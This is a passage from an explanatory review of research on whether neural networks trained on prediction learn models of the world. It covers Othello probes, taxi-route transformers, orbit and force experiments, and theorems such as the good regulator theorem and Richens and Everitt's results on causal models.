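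RRXOR has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between belief states in the network's representation. The correct distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements, while the distances between next-bit probabilities accounted for only 31%. So the network retained distinctions that don't affect the prediction of the next bit. The regression succeeded only when it used activations from all the layers together, which makes sense because the last layer needs only the information relevant to the next bit.

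This fits the theory, but the theory doesn't strictly imply it for transformers. The argument about notes applies to networks that carry a running memory. A transformer can look back at the earlier symbols each time it makes a prediction, so it might recompute what it needs. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and present it as a hypothesis. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so perfect prediction doesn't require this geometry, even though training tends to produce it. They didn't test whether their trained network uses these beliefs to make its predictions.

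### Later tests on larger models

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the 2024 result more strongly, as showing that transformers that minimise their prediction error "must" represent the probabilities of the whole future. To explain how they do so, it interprets attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different positions, as moving information around within the space of possible beliefs to build up the geometry. Researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which, unlike transformers, carry a running memory.

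*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A "teacher" model wrote documents under the influence of a hidden variable that moved between eight states arranged in a ring. A "student" model then learned to predict the documents without access to the teacher. A regression fitted on 4,000 documents and tested on another 1,000 showed that the student's belief states were a noisier version of the correct ones.

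Another model, which was trained on the eight states equally often but hadn't learned their order, did almost as well. Its R², the share of the variation the regression accounts for, was about 0.08 lower. The student's success may therefore have come mostly from recognising which state a passage resembles, rather than from having learned how the states change.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models with up to 9 billion parameters, without training them further. They gave the models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed, and the models had to learn the patterns from the prompts. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off. Regressions recovered the correct belief states with R² values between 0.83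 and 0.99.

They also tested whether the models use this information by overwriting the part of the residual stream that the regression had identified. Their main replacements left the predictions about as good as before, but inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 experiment's because it comes from intervening on the network, not just from a correlation.

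The models' actual predictions were less impressive. Across the four families of processes, the paper's main model had the same median accuracy as a forecaster who sees only the last 3.4 to 4.7 letters. The smallest model sometimes did no better than a forecaster who sees only one. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the models don't make full use of the information they hold. In most cases, a separate read-out fitted to an intermediate layer predicted the next letter better than the model's own output.

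Someone with a short memory can also achieve a high R². In the even process, remembering only the last ten symbols is enough to estimate the parity with an R² of 0.97, but not to count a long run of 1s. The RRXOR test and the interventions are therefore better evidence of what a network tracks than the R² values. All these experiments test whether networks track the present state of a process. Recovering the rules of a game, the map of a city or the law behind an orbit is a different achievement, which researchers have tested separately.

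### Does prediction favour the wrong variables?

A single-author preprint comes to a much more pessimistic conclusion. Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, claims that the best predictive representation of a system tracks its environment instead of the system, and that larger networks can't fix this. The main example has two variables, a system s and an environment e:

next s = 0.05s − 0.9e + noise
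next e = 0.98e + noise.

An *encoder* combines the two into a single number, y = w₁s + w₂e, where w₁² + w₂² = 1. Its score depends on how well the present value of y predicts the next one. The weights therefore also determine what has to be predicted, and the encoder can get a low error if they produce a y that hardly varies.

| What the encoder keeps | Variance of y | Prediction error | Share of variance predicted |
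|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 2.31 | 0.174 | 92% |
| Environment only | 2.53 | 0.100 | 96% |
| Best mixture | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.2% |

The last column follows from Liu's formulas. In the winning mixture, the movements of s and e almost cancel, leaving nearly pure noise, so its present value is almost useless for predicting its next one. The mixture also gives slightly more weight to the system (0.72) than to the environment (0.69), contrary to the theorem that this example is supposed to prove.

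Liu then trained neural encoders on 539 versions of the problem, with five runs each. Their errors were on average 99.3% lower than those of the best linear encoders. But the preprint mentions no limit on the size of the number an encoder produces, so the neural encoders could have reduced the error by shrinking that number alone towards zero. Liu also measured "causal fidelity", which is 1 if an encoder responds only to the system and 0 if it responds only to the environment. The neural encoders averaged 0.49, so they were about equally sensitive to both.

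The preprint uses "causal" for the variables that somebody has chosen to call the system, regardless of what causes what. In the main example, the environment is the main cause of the system's next value, with a coefficient of −0.9 compared with 0.05 for the system itself. When Liu changes the task to predicting that value, the best encoder relies almost entirely on the environment and has an error of 0.050, compared with 0.174 for the system-only encoder. Liu presents this as a failure, but the encoder is tracking the main cause, and no predictor could do better because 0.050 is the variance of the system's noise.

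Another experiment used recurrent networks and a simulated spring driven by a hidden environment. Networks that had to predict both the spring and the environment were "environment-dominant" in 55% of runs, compared with 24% for networks that predicted only the spring. The preprint's supplement calls this signal weak because the two correlations being compared were usually almost equal. Only one of the 100 networks qualifies if one correlation must be more than 5% larger than the other.

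Liu puts more weight on what happened when the environment changed. The error of the networks that predicted both variables rose by a factor of 1.82, while the error of those that predicted only the spring stayed the same. But the change doubled the size of the environment's random shocks, which only the first group had to predict. If the error covers both variables, the larger shocks alone would raise even a perfect predictor's error by a factor of about 1.92. The difference therefore reflects what the networks had to predict and isn't evidence that either group learned a worse representation.

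Liu extends the conclusion to language models, but only part of it applies, because their training fixes the target. A network has to predict the next token in the text and can't improve its score by choosing an easier one. A predictor with limited memory will still keep whatever reduces its total error most. For example, a forecaster that can store only a few numbers and is scored on one storm and a hundred slow-moving tides might do best to forget the storm.

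## Whether trained networks recover the rules behind their data

A network can track the state of a process without knowing its rules, just as someone who sees a chessboard after every move knows where the pieces are without knowing how a knight moves. To test whether networks also recover the rules, researchers train them on sequences from a fully understood world, such as a board game, a street map or a solar system, and compare what the networks learned with the truth. "World model" can mean a representation of the states, the rules or both, so it matters which an experiment tested.

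### Finding the board in a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written list of moves gives only the squares, so a reader has to trace the earlier moves to work out a disc's current colour.

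In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in such lists. They gave it 20 million games of random legal moves, but no rules, no board and no information about which squares are neighbours. In new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. On test games it had never seen, this copy's top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time.

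They then looked for the board with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the numbers inside a network. Their best probe got only 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26% wrong when applied to an untrained network, and always guessing "empty" would get 47% wrong.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the numbers inside it until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could reach, with an average of 0.06 errors per case. This is good evidence that the network's predictions depend on its representation of the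 board.

Their successful probe was a small neural network. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white, while the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Black discs belong to that player on odd-numbered moves and to the opponent on even-numbered ones, and no weighted sum of a disc's owner and the turn can give its colour. A linear probe trained to label squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right about 99.6% of them. The researchers could also change the network's predictions by adding a single list of numbers at each layer, with 0.10 errors per case.

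The result doesn't seem to depend on one kind of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' representations to the board without supervision.

### Many small rules

These experiments show that the network tracks the state of the board, but not how it works out that state. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, concludes that it probably uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 aren't blank, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to hold the opponent's discs. This gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 belongs to the player, and later layers then have to correct it. Each rule gives imperfect evidence of a disc's colour, but the network combines enough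 rules to be right nearly all the time.

The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 local patterns of discs that make some move legal. In three of the later layers, the researchers found units that detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other units respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

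The report doesn't rule out that the network also contains a compact general method. In the comments, readers questioned whether the contrast with a "real" algorithm was fair. One pointed out that the obvious method updates the board one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, while the network has only eight layers. Another said that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, and that nobody would recognise the algorithm if those checks ran in parallel. That seems right, and it means that a collection of small rules can be as good as a general one if it covers every case. The network's collection doesn't quite cover every case, because the network occasionally chooses an illegal move, which a simple Othello program would never do.

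### A street map with impossible streets

Legal predictions are a poor test of whether a network has learned the rules, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show with a variant of the game Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the game, can make an illegal move only if at least one column is full. No column is full in

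(1000/1001)⁷ = 99.3%

of the possible boards, so the program nearly always makes a legal move despite having no information about the board. The researchers prove that a network has recovered the rules if it is always exactly right about which tokens can come next. The example shows that being almost always right doesn't mean that it has almost recovered them.

Two different states may allow the same moves for many steps. For systems with finitely many states, the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some sequence of moves is possible from one state and not from the other, but that sequence may be long. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. A network should allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state. If the sequences lead to different states, the network should allow a continuation that is possible from only one of those states after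 the sequence that leads there, and reject it after the other.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. They took the pick-up and drop-off points of real rides and wrote routes between those points as directions such as "east" and "north", using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some of the networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on a map with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and some from random walks.

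The networks chose legal next turns nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and their internal numbers seemed to encode the taxi's location. But they did badly on the tests of longer continuations. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by each network's directions, it contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. The networks' route planning also broke down when the taxi was forced to take detours.

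The failures under detours are probably better evidence than the maps, because drawing a map from a network's directions requires choices about how to fit the streets together. A detour takes the taxi to places the shortest route would never go, so directions that worked only along familiar routes fail. According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, the networks trained on random choices formed more accurate world models, perhaps because they had seen a wider variety of possible next steps. None of them did well at forming a coherent model of the city, though one did form a coherent model of Othello.

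These failures show that a network can give excellent directions without an accurate map, at least when no roads are closed. But the networks tested date from 2024 and learned from directions alone, so a network with other data or more training might not fail.

### How the inductive bias probe works

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a different test, which examines how a trained network learns something new from a few examples. Many generalisations fit a few examples equally well, so a learner has to prefer some to others, and this preference is its *inductive bias*. A network that had learned the board in Othello should generalise according to the board. The test is called an inductive bias probe, and for a world with finitely many states it has five steps.

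1. Choose a world model, which specifies the state that each sequence leads to.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences, which means continuing its training on this new task.
4. Record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
5. Start again from the original network with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Many of the predictions have no right answer, because the examples may not include the state in question. The researchers therefore compare predictions for pairs of sequences:

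respecting state = P(same label | same state)
distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different states).

They rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that gave every sequence the same label would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

The simplest world tested is a walk along a line with five positions. Each token moves the walker left, moves it right or leaves it where it is. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both lead to position 2, so a network that generalises by position should give them the same label. The table shows some of the results for this walk and for Othello. Unlike transformers, LSTM and Mamba-2 networks keep a running memory.

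| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

All the trained networks predicted legal moves on the line 100% of the time. In Othello they did so more than 99% of the time according to the paper's table, though the text gives about 90%. But none of them reliably generalised by position or by board. The transformer did worst on the line, and its scores fell further as the researchers added positions.

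### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that allow the same next moves, rather than generalising by board. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four types of network showed the same pattern, both in Othello and on the line.

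They also fine-tuned networks to draw the board. Even when the drawing was wrong, the legal moves on it often matched those on the real board.

This grouping makes sense given how the networks were scored. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so the best forecast of the next move depends only on which moves are legal. A network can therefore give the same forecast for two boards with the same legal moves without scoring worse. The rest of the board matters only for later moves, and a transformer can recompute it from the list of moves when needed.

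The evidence for this explanation isn't conclusive. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways too, and the three middle positions on the line have the same legal moves but are also neighbours. A network might confuse them because of these other similarities.

The distinguishing measure has a similar problem. The ideal network in this test treats two boards as unrelated even if they differ by a single disc. A person who understood the board perfectly would probably guess that nearly identical boards have the same label, and so would score lower.

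The scores published by Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks that do better on their measures are worse at learning new tasks about the board, such as saying which player has more discs. Vafa and colleagues argue that their measures matter because the opposite is true. They divide the respecting score by one minus the distinguishing score, so that a higher ratio is better, and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on three tasks, but without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores of the ten networks, five trained and five untrained, the correlations have the same sizes but are all negative. They remain negative when one untrained network with an extreme ratio is left out.

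In Othello, the untrained transformer did better than the trained one on the probe, but the trained one correctly identified which player had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. So training on moves taught the network something useful about the board that the probe didn't detect, even though the network didn't generalise from 100 random labels in the way the probe requires.

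### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main example is planetary motion. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around stars and recorded positions at regular intervals, sorting each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions.

The network predicted planets' positions well in solar systems it wasn't trained on, with an R² above 0.9999. That R² is less impressive than it sounds, because planets move little between observations. Based on the errors the paper reports, simply predicting that each planet stays where it is would give an R² of about 0.998. The network's average squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than this rule's for the next step and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

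In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers ran a version of the inductive bias probe whose labels were simple functions of this state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states and different predictions for orbits with similar states.

They also tested the law of gravitation directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

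F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the planets of our solar system, labelling 1% of the points with the true force, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems, and used *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits the data, to describe its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems.

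| Sample | Formula for the network's forces, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these equations is close to Newton's law, and three of them don't contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and had it estimate each force from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression on that method's predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

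This comparison favours the simple method, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a network can hardly infer it from the planet's positions. The researchers partly made up for this by giving the network two labelled points from each test system. Other versions of the experiment suggest that the missing masses weren't the main problem. The network still failed when they rescaled the forces on each planet in our solar system so that its mass made no difference. It also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the formula was m₁/eʳ.

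Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and a search for a formula can give a different answer each time if the predictions are messy. A safer conclusion is that the forces the network predicted didn't follow any simple law. Its accurate predictions of orbits therefore didn't give it a useful starting point for learning about forces.

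### Language models in 2025

Unlike the orbit network, language models have been trained on many physics books. In an appendix to their July 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three of these models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the true strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the strength at the others. They did this for five solar systems. The prompt described the orbit but referred to the forces only as "outcomes".

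A person who suspected that the outcomes were forces could have solved this quickly. The masses don't change within a system, so the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant. In the paper's example, both labelled values give 0.0212, and dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance gives the force at any other point. Most of the models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law from any of them. The formulas it found were simpler than those for the orbit network, but that may only be because there was less data.

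Any of these models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. The test measured whether they would recognise an unlabelled case of it, which is a separate ability and arguably a better sign of understanding. But the test was small, with only five solar systems, and the researchers couldn't fine-tune the models as they had their own network. The models are also more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about those of late 2026.

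More recent surveys don't settle the question for language models either. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that predicting tokens in sufficiently diverse data may implicitly teach a network how actions change the world, and that explicit training on records of actions and their results can improve this learning. *World Models* (2026) says that when language models simulate the results of actions, their errors build up and make long simulations much less accurate.

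### Ellipses or forces

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford published *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply to the orbit experiment. They argue that the network failed because of specific design choices, and that a transformer can learn to represent forces if researchers change them.

One of these choices was sorting positions into bins. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each of the 7,000 bins, so nothing tells it that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It has to learn this from the data. When Liu and colleagues examined the original network, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from its bin's list of numbers with an R² of only 0.86. They consider this fatal for learning about gravity, since calculating a distance requires an accurate map. In experiments with simpler data, they found that with V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the map followed

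1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

This may be only part of the explanation. The original network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have had precise information about them in some form, even if a linear probe couldn't recover it from those lists.

A network can also take the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. But to predict a long orbit, it has to use its own earlier predictions as inputs, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. To deal with this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct answer exact, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the network using continuous coordinates predicted better than the one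 using bins at every amount of data they tried.

This network still represented orbits mainly as ellipses. The researchers then limited how many past positions it could see. Newton's law requires only two, because over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network that sees just two of the planet's positions lacks only the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. To predict the next position, it has to calculate something equivalent to that acceleration. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along the curve.

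The researchers used linear probes to look for the forces and for the size, shape and direction of the ellipse. They searched many places in each network and reported the highest R².

| Positions the network can see | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The force result is weaker evidence than it looks. By the equation above, a linear probe can get the acceleration by adding and subtracting the last two positions and a good prediction of the next. We should therefore expect to find the acceleration's horizontal and vertical components in any network that predicts well from two positions. The researchers also recovered the total strength of the force, which is better evidence because it can't be calculated by adding and subtracting positions.

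Liu and colleagues also used a different test from the one the original network had failed. They asked whether a probe could find the forces inside a network, while Vafa and colleagues had asked whether a network would predict forces correctly after fine-tuning. A network could pass the probe test and still fail the fine-tuning test.

The network with the longer context predicted orbits better, because fitting a curve to 100 positions averages out small errors, while calculating a force from two positions doesn't. Researchers who chose between the two networks by score, as in a prediction game, would therefore have chosen the one that fits ellipses over the one that calculates forces.

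Both networks were trained on the same kind of orbits to predict a planet's next position, but one could use more past positions than the other. The architecture, not the objective, therefore determined whether a network represented ellipses or forces. The data didn't favor either representation, because each simulated planet moved undisturbed around a single fixed sun, where ellipses and Newton's law predict the same path. Orbits disturbed by a passing star, for example, might have given an advantage to the network that calculates forces. Liu and colleagues speculate that such a network would do better in situations unlike its training data.

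They present their changes as simple and general. Continuous coordinates are, but they chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Scientists studying an unknown process wouldn't know what context length to choose, though they could try several. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation with a different kind of network by building in Newton's laws of motion, which requires far more prior knowledge.

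### What a probe can show

Much of the evidence in these experiments comes from probes, and a successful probe shows only that a network contains some information. Li and colleagues' probe correctly identified the state of 74% of squares even in an untrained network, because the list of moves already contains a lot of information about the board and random calculations don't destroy all of it. A sufficiently powerful probe could also work out the board from the moves by itself, so its success would reflect the probe's ability rather than what the network had learned. The comparison with an untrained network therefore matters, and a linear probe that succeeds is usually better evidence than a more complicated one.

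A failed probe can also mislead, because probes find only what researchers think to look for, in a form they have guessed. If researchers had stopped after using linear probes to look for black and white discs, they might have concluded that the Othello network had no clear representation of the board. The network did have a very clear one, but it represented discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

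To learn whether a network uses the information it contains, researchers have to change that information and see whether the predictions change. Editing the Othello network's represented board changed its predicted moves even in late games, with 0.11 errors per case. But the network seems to use the board alongside other methods. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because few empty squares are left and most of them are legal. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore goes a little too far when it takes the Othello edits to show that the represented board causally determines the network's output.

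In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report similar evidence for a much stronger player, the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They found that it represents the best moves it could make later in the game, and that in some positions these representations are crucial to the move it chooses.

Such experiments can show that a network uses a representation for its training task, but the network may not use it for anything else. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the Othello network as a compelling example of an internal model of something external. This is well supported as a claim about the state of the board. Testing whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new question requires giving it one, as the detour and force-prediction tests did.

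## Tasks that cannot be done well without a model of the world

Experiments on trained networks show what those particular networks learned, but several theorems state that any system that does certain tasks well enough must contain information about how the world works, however it was built or trained. Most of these tasks involve choosing actions rather than giving probabilities.

### The good regulator theorem

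In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator, such as a thermostat, keeps an outcome steady while conditions change. Their ideal regulator minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose an automatic pump in a cellar sometimes runs and sometimes doesn't in the same weather, so the cellar is sometimes dry and sometimes wet. The cellar's condition would be more predictable if, in that weather, the pump always produced the condition that is more common overall. If running and not running lead to the same result, a pump that always did one or the other would be simpler and work just as well. The simplest ideal regulator therefore always does the same thing in the same circumstances, which is all that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves.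 They counted the resulting rule, which assigns an action to each state of the system, as a model of the system.

That is a very weak sense of "model". If running the pump all the time keeps the cellar dry in any weather, a pump with no controls is an ideal regulator, and its rule counts as a model of the weather. The rule of a pump that keeps the cellar permanently flooded also counts, because the theorem concerns only how steady the outcome is.

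In 2021 John Wentworth repaired the theorem by changing the task. His regulator sees only evidence about the state of the system, and it must choose what to remember before it learns which decision it will face. Suppose someone reads the weather instruments in the morning, writes a note and forgets the readings. In the afternoon they must make a decision from the note alone. If the decision is always whether to carry an umbrella, which is worth doing when the chance of a storm is above 0.2, the note can be just "yes" or "no". Readings that put the chance at 0.723 and at 0.8 can lead to the same note.

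But suppose the afternoon's decision might instead be whether to cancel a boat trip, and cancelling is worthwhile only if the chance of a storm is above 0.75. The note must then distinguish 0.723 from 0.8. If the possible decisions are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities would lead to different choices in at least one of them, the note must contain the probability of each state given the evidence. Wentworth showed that the shortest adequate note contains exactly this information.

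Here the need for a model comes from the range of decisions. The same reasoning works in reverse, and later theorems rely on this: an observer who sees where someone's decision changes can work out the probability behind it.

### How decisions reveal a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, recover causes as well as probabilities from an agent's decisions. Their agent makes one decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and on other variables. They consider how well the agent would decide after interventions on those variables. An intervention can fix a variable or change its value by a simple rule, such as reversing it. Interventions can also be mixed, so that one happens with probability q and another otherwise. The agent knows or works out which mixture applies, but isn't told what the effects will be.

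*Regret* is how far the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible one. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret under any mixture of these interventions, its decisions determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its score. If the regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

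The earlier umbrella decision, with 2 points lost for carrying one and 10 for getting caught in a storm without it, shows how this works. Let p be the chance of a storm after someone lowers the air pressure artificially. Suppose a mixture lowers the pressure with probability q and otherwise prevents the storm altogether. The chance of a storm is then qp, so the agent should carry an umbrella when

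10qp > 2, or q > 0.2/p.

An observer can raise q from 0 to 1, note where the agent starts to carry the umbrella, and calculate p.

An agent that thinks low pressure causes storms takes p to be 0.8, so it carries an umbrella once q reaches 0.25. An agent that wrongly thinks storms cause low pressure takes p to be 0.31 and carries one only once q reaches 0.645. The two agents would tie in a prediction game. But when q is 0.6, the true chance of a storm is 0.48, and the second agent leaves its umbrella at home. It loses 4.8 points on average, while the first agent carries its umbrella and loses 2.

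Three such tests recover the whole model of pressure and storms from the decisions of an agent that always chooses correctly.

| With probability q | Otherwise | Decision changes at | Implied chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone lowers the pressure | Someone prevents a storm | q = 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Someone raises the pressure | Someone causes a storm | q = 0.889 | 0.1 |
| Nobody interferes | Someone prevents a storm | q = 0.645 | 0.31 |

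The probability of a storm is 0.8 when pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise, which shows that pressure affects storms. For storms to occur on 31% of days, low pressure must occur on 30% of days, because 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1 points, it might start to carry the umbrella at any q between 0.2375 and 0.2625 in the first test, so the estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. With a regret of up to 0.2 points, the estimate could range from 0.73 to 0.89. Some causal effects will therefore be too weak to detect.

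If an agent decides well after every intervention, its decisions are enough to work out how all the variables that lead to its score affect each other. The theorem may seem circular, since such an agent has in effect been answering questions about interventions. But it is less obvious that its decisions would reveal so much, because the agent makes only one kind of decision and may observe very little. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any intervention. The same model would work for any other score based on the same variables.

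### What the causal theorem leaves out

The theorem applies only when the agent's decision does not affect the variables used to score it. Carrying an umbrella meets this condition, as do most forecasts and classifications, but steering a car or treating a patient does not. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the decisions for which people most need to know the effects of their own actions. Richens and Everitt say the condition mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect the results to extend to other decisions.

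The theorem also has rare exceptions among the tasks that meet this condition. For example, a variable might affect how widely an outcome varies but not its average. If the expected score depends only on the average, changing this variable never changes the best decision, so the agent can ignore it. Such cases require an exact coincidence in the numbers, so the theorem holds for almost all causal models, in the same sense as Bareinboim and colleagues' result about Pearl's levels.

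The range of interventions matters more in practice. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable that affects its score, including those it can't observe. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A doctor who stays on the same kind of ward might do well with cues alone. The theorem is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's finding that cues improved predictions in new places, because the changes between those places were much more limited.

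The theorem also doesn't provide a way to train such an agent. If a set of records can't show whether pressure causes storms or storms cause pressure, no method of learning from those records alone can guarantee good decisions after someone changes the pressure. Richens and Everitt describe adapting to new conditions as containing a hidden causal discovery problem. Rewarding an agent for robust decisions encourages it to learn the causal model, but the agent still needs data or assumptions from which to learn it.

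### The either-or bet

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions change the world. It defines a world model as the *transition probabilities*, which give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The paper assumes that there are finitely many states, the agent always sees the current one, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

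The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals that it must achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. The agent's *failure rate*, δ, is the largest fraction by which its probability of success can fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.54.

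Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability p and then swings shut. Someone gives it a choice of two ways to succeed:

- press a red button, then push the door 25 times and have it open at most 14 times
- press a blue button, then push the door 25 times and have it open more than 14 times.

The robot has to press a button before it starts pushing. If p is 0.6, the chance of at most 14 openings is 0.414 and the chance of more is 0.586, so the robot should press blue. If the limit is 15 instead of 14, these chances become 0.575 and 0.425, so it should press red.

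An observer who asks about every limit from 0 to 25 can find the lowest limit, k, at which the robot presses red. Here k is 15, so the observer estimates p as 15/25 = 0.6. This matches the true value exactly only by chance, since 25 pushes give estimates in steps of 0.04. The observer can therefore infer the probability from the robot's choices, though the robot never states one. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the full set of transition probabilities.

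An imperfect robot may change its choice at a slightly wrong limit. With a failure rate of 0.1, the robot in this example must still change at 15. With a failure rate of 0.3, it could change at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate would be between 0.56 and 0.64.

The general proof goes as follows. Let N be the number of attempts and X the number of successes. At the limit where the choice changes, the chance that X is at most k and the chance that X is at least k must each be no less than (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is one half for a perfect agent. A standard inequality, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, then limits how far k can be from the average number of successes, Np:

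|k − Np| ≤ √(Np(1 − p) / (1 − δ)).

Dividing by N gives the error in the estimate. Each attempt needs two sub-goals, one for going to the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the button adds another. The depth is therefore n = 2N + 1, and writing P for the true transition probability,

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table shows the largest possible error when P is 0.5.

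| Failure rate | Depth 51 (25 attempts) | Depth 501 (250 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
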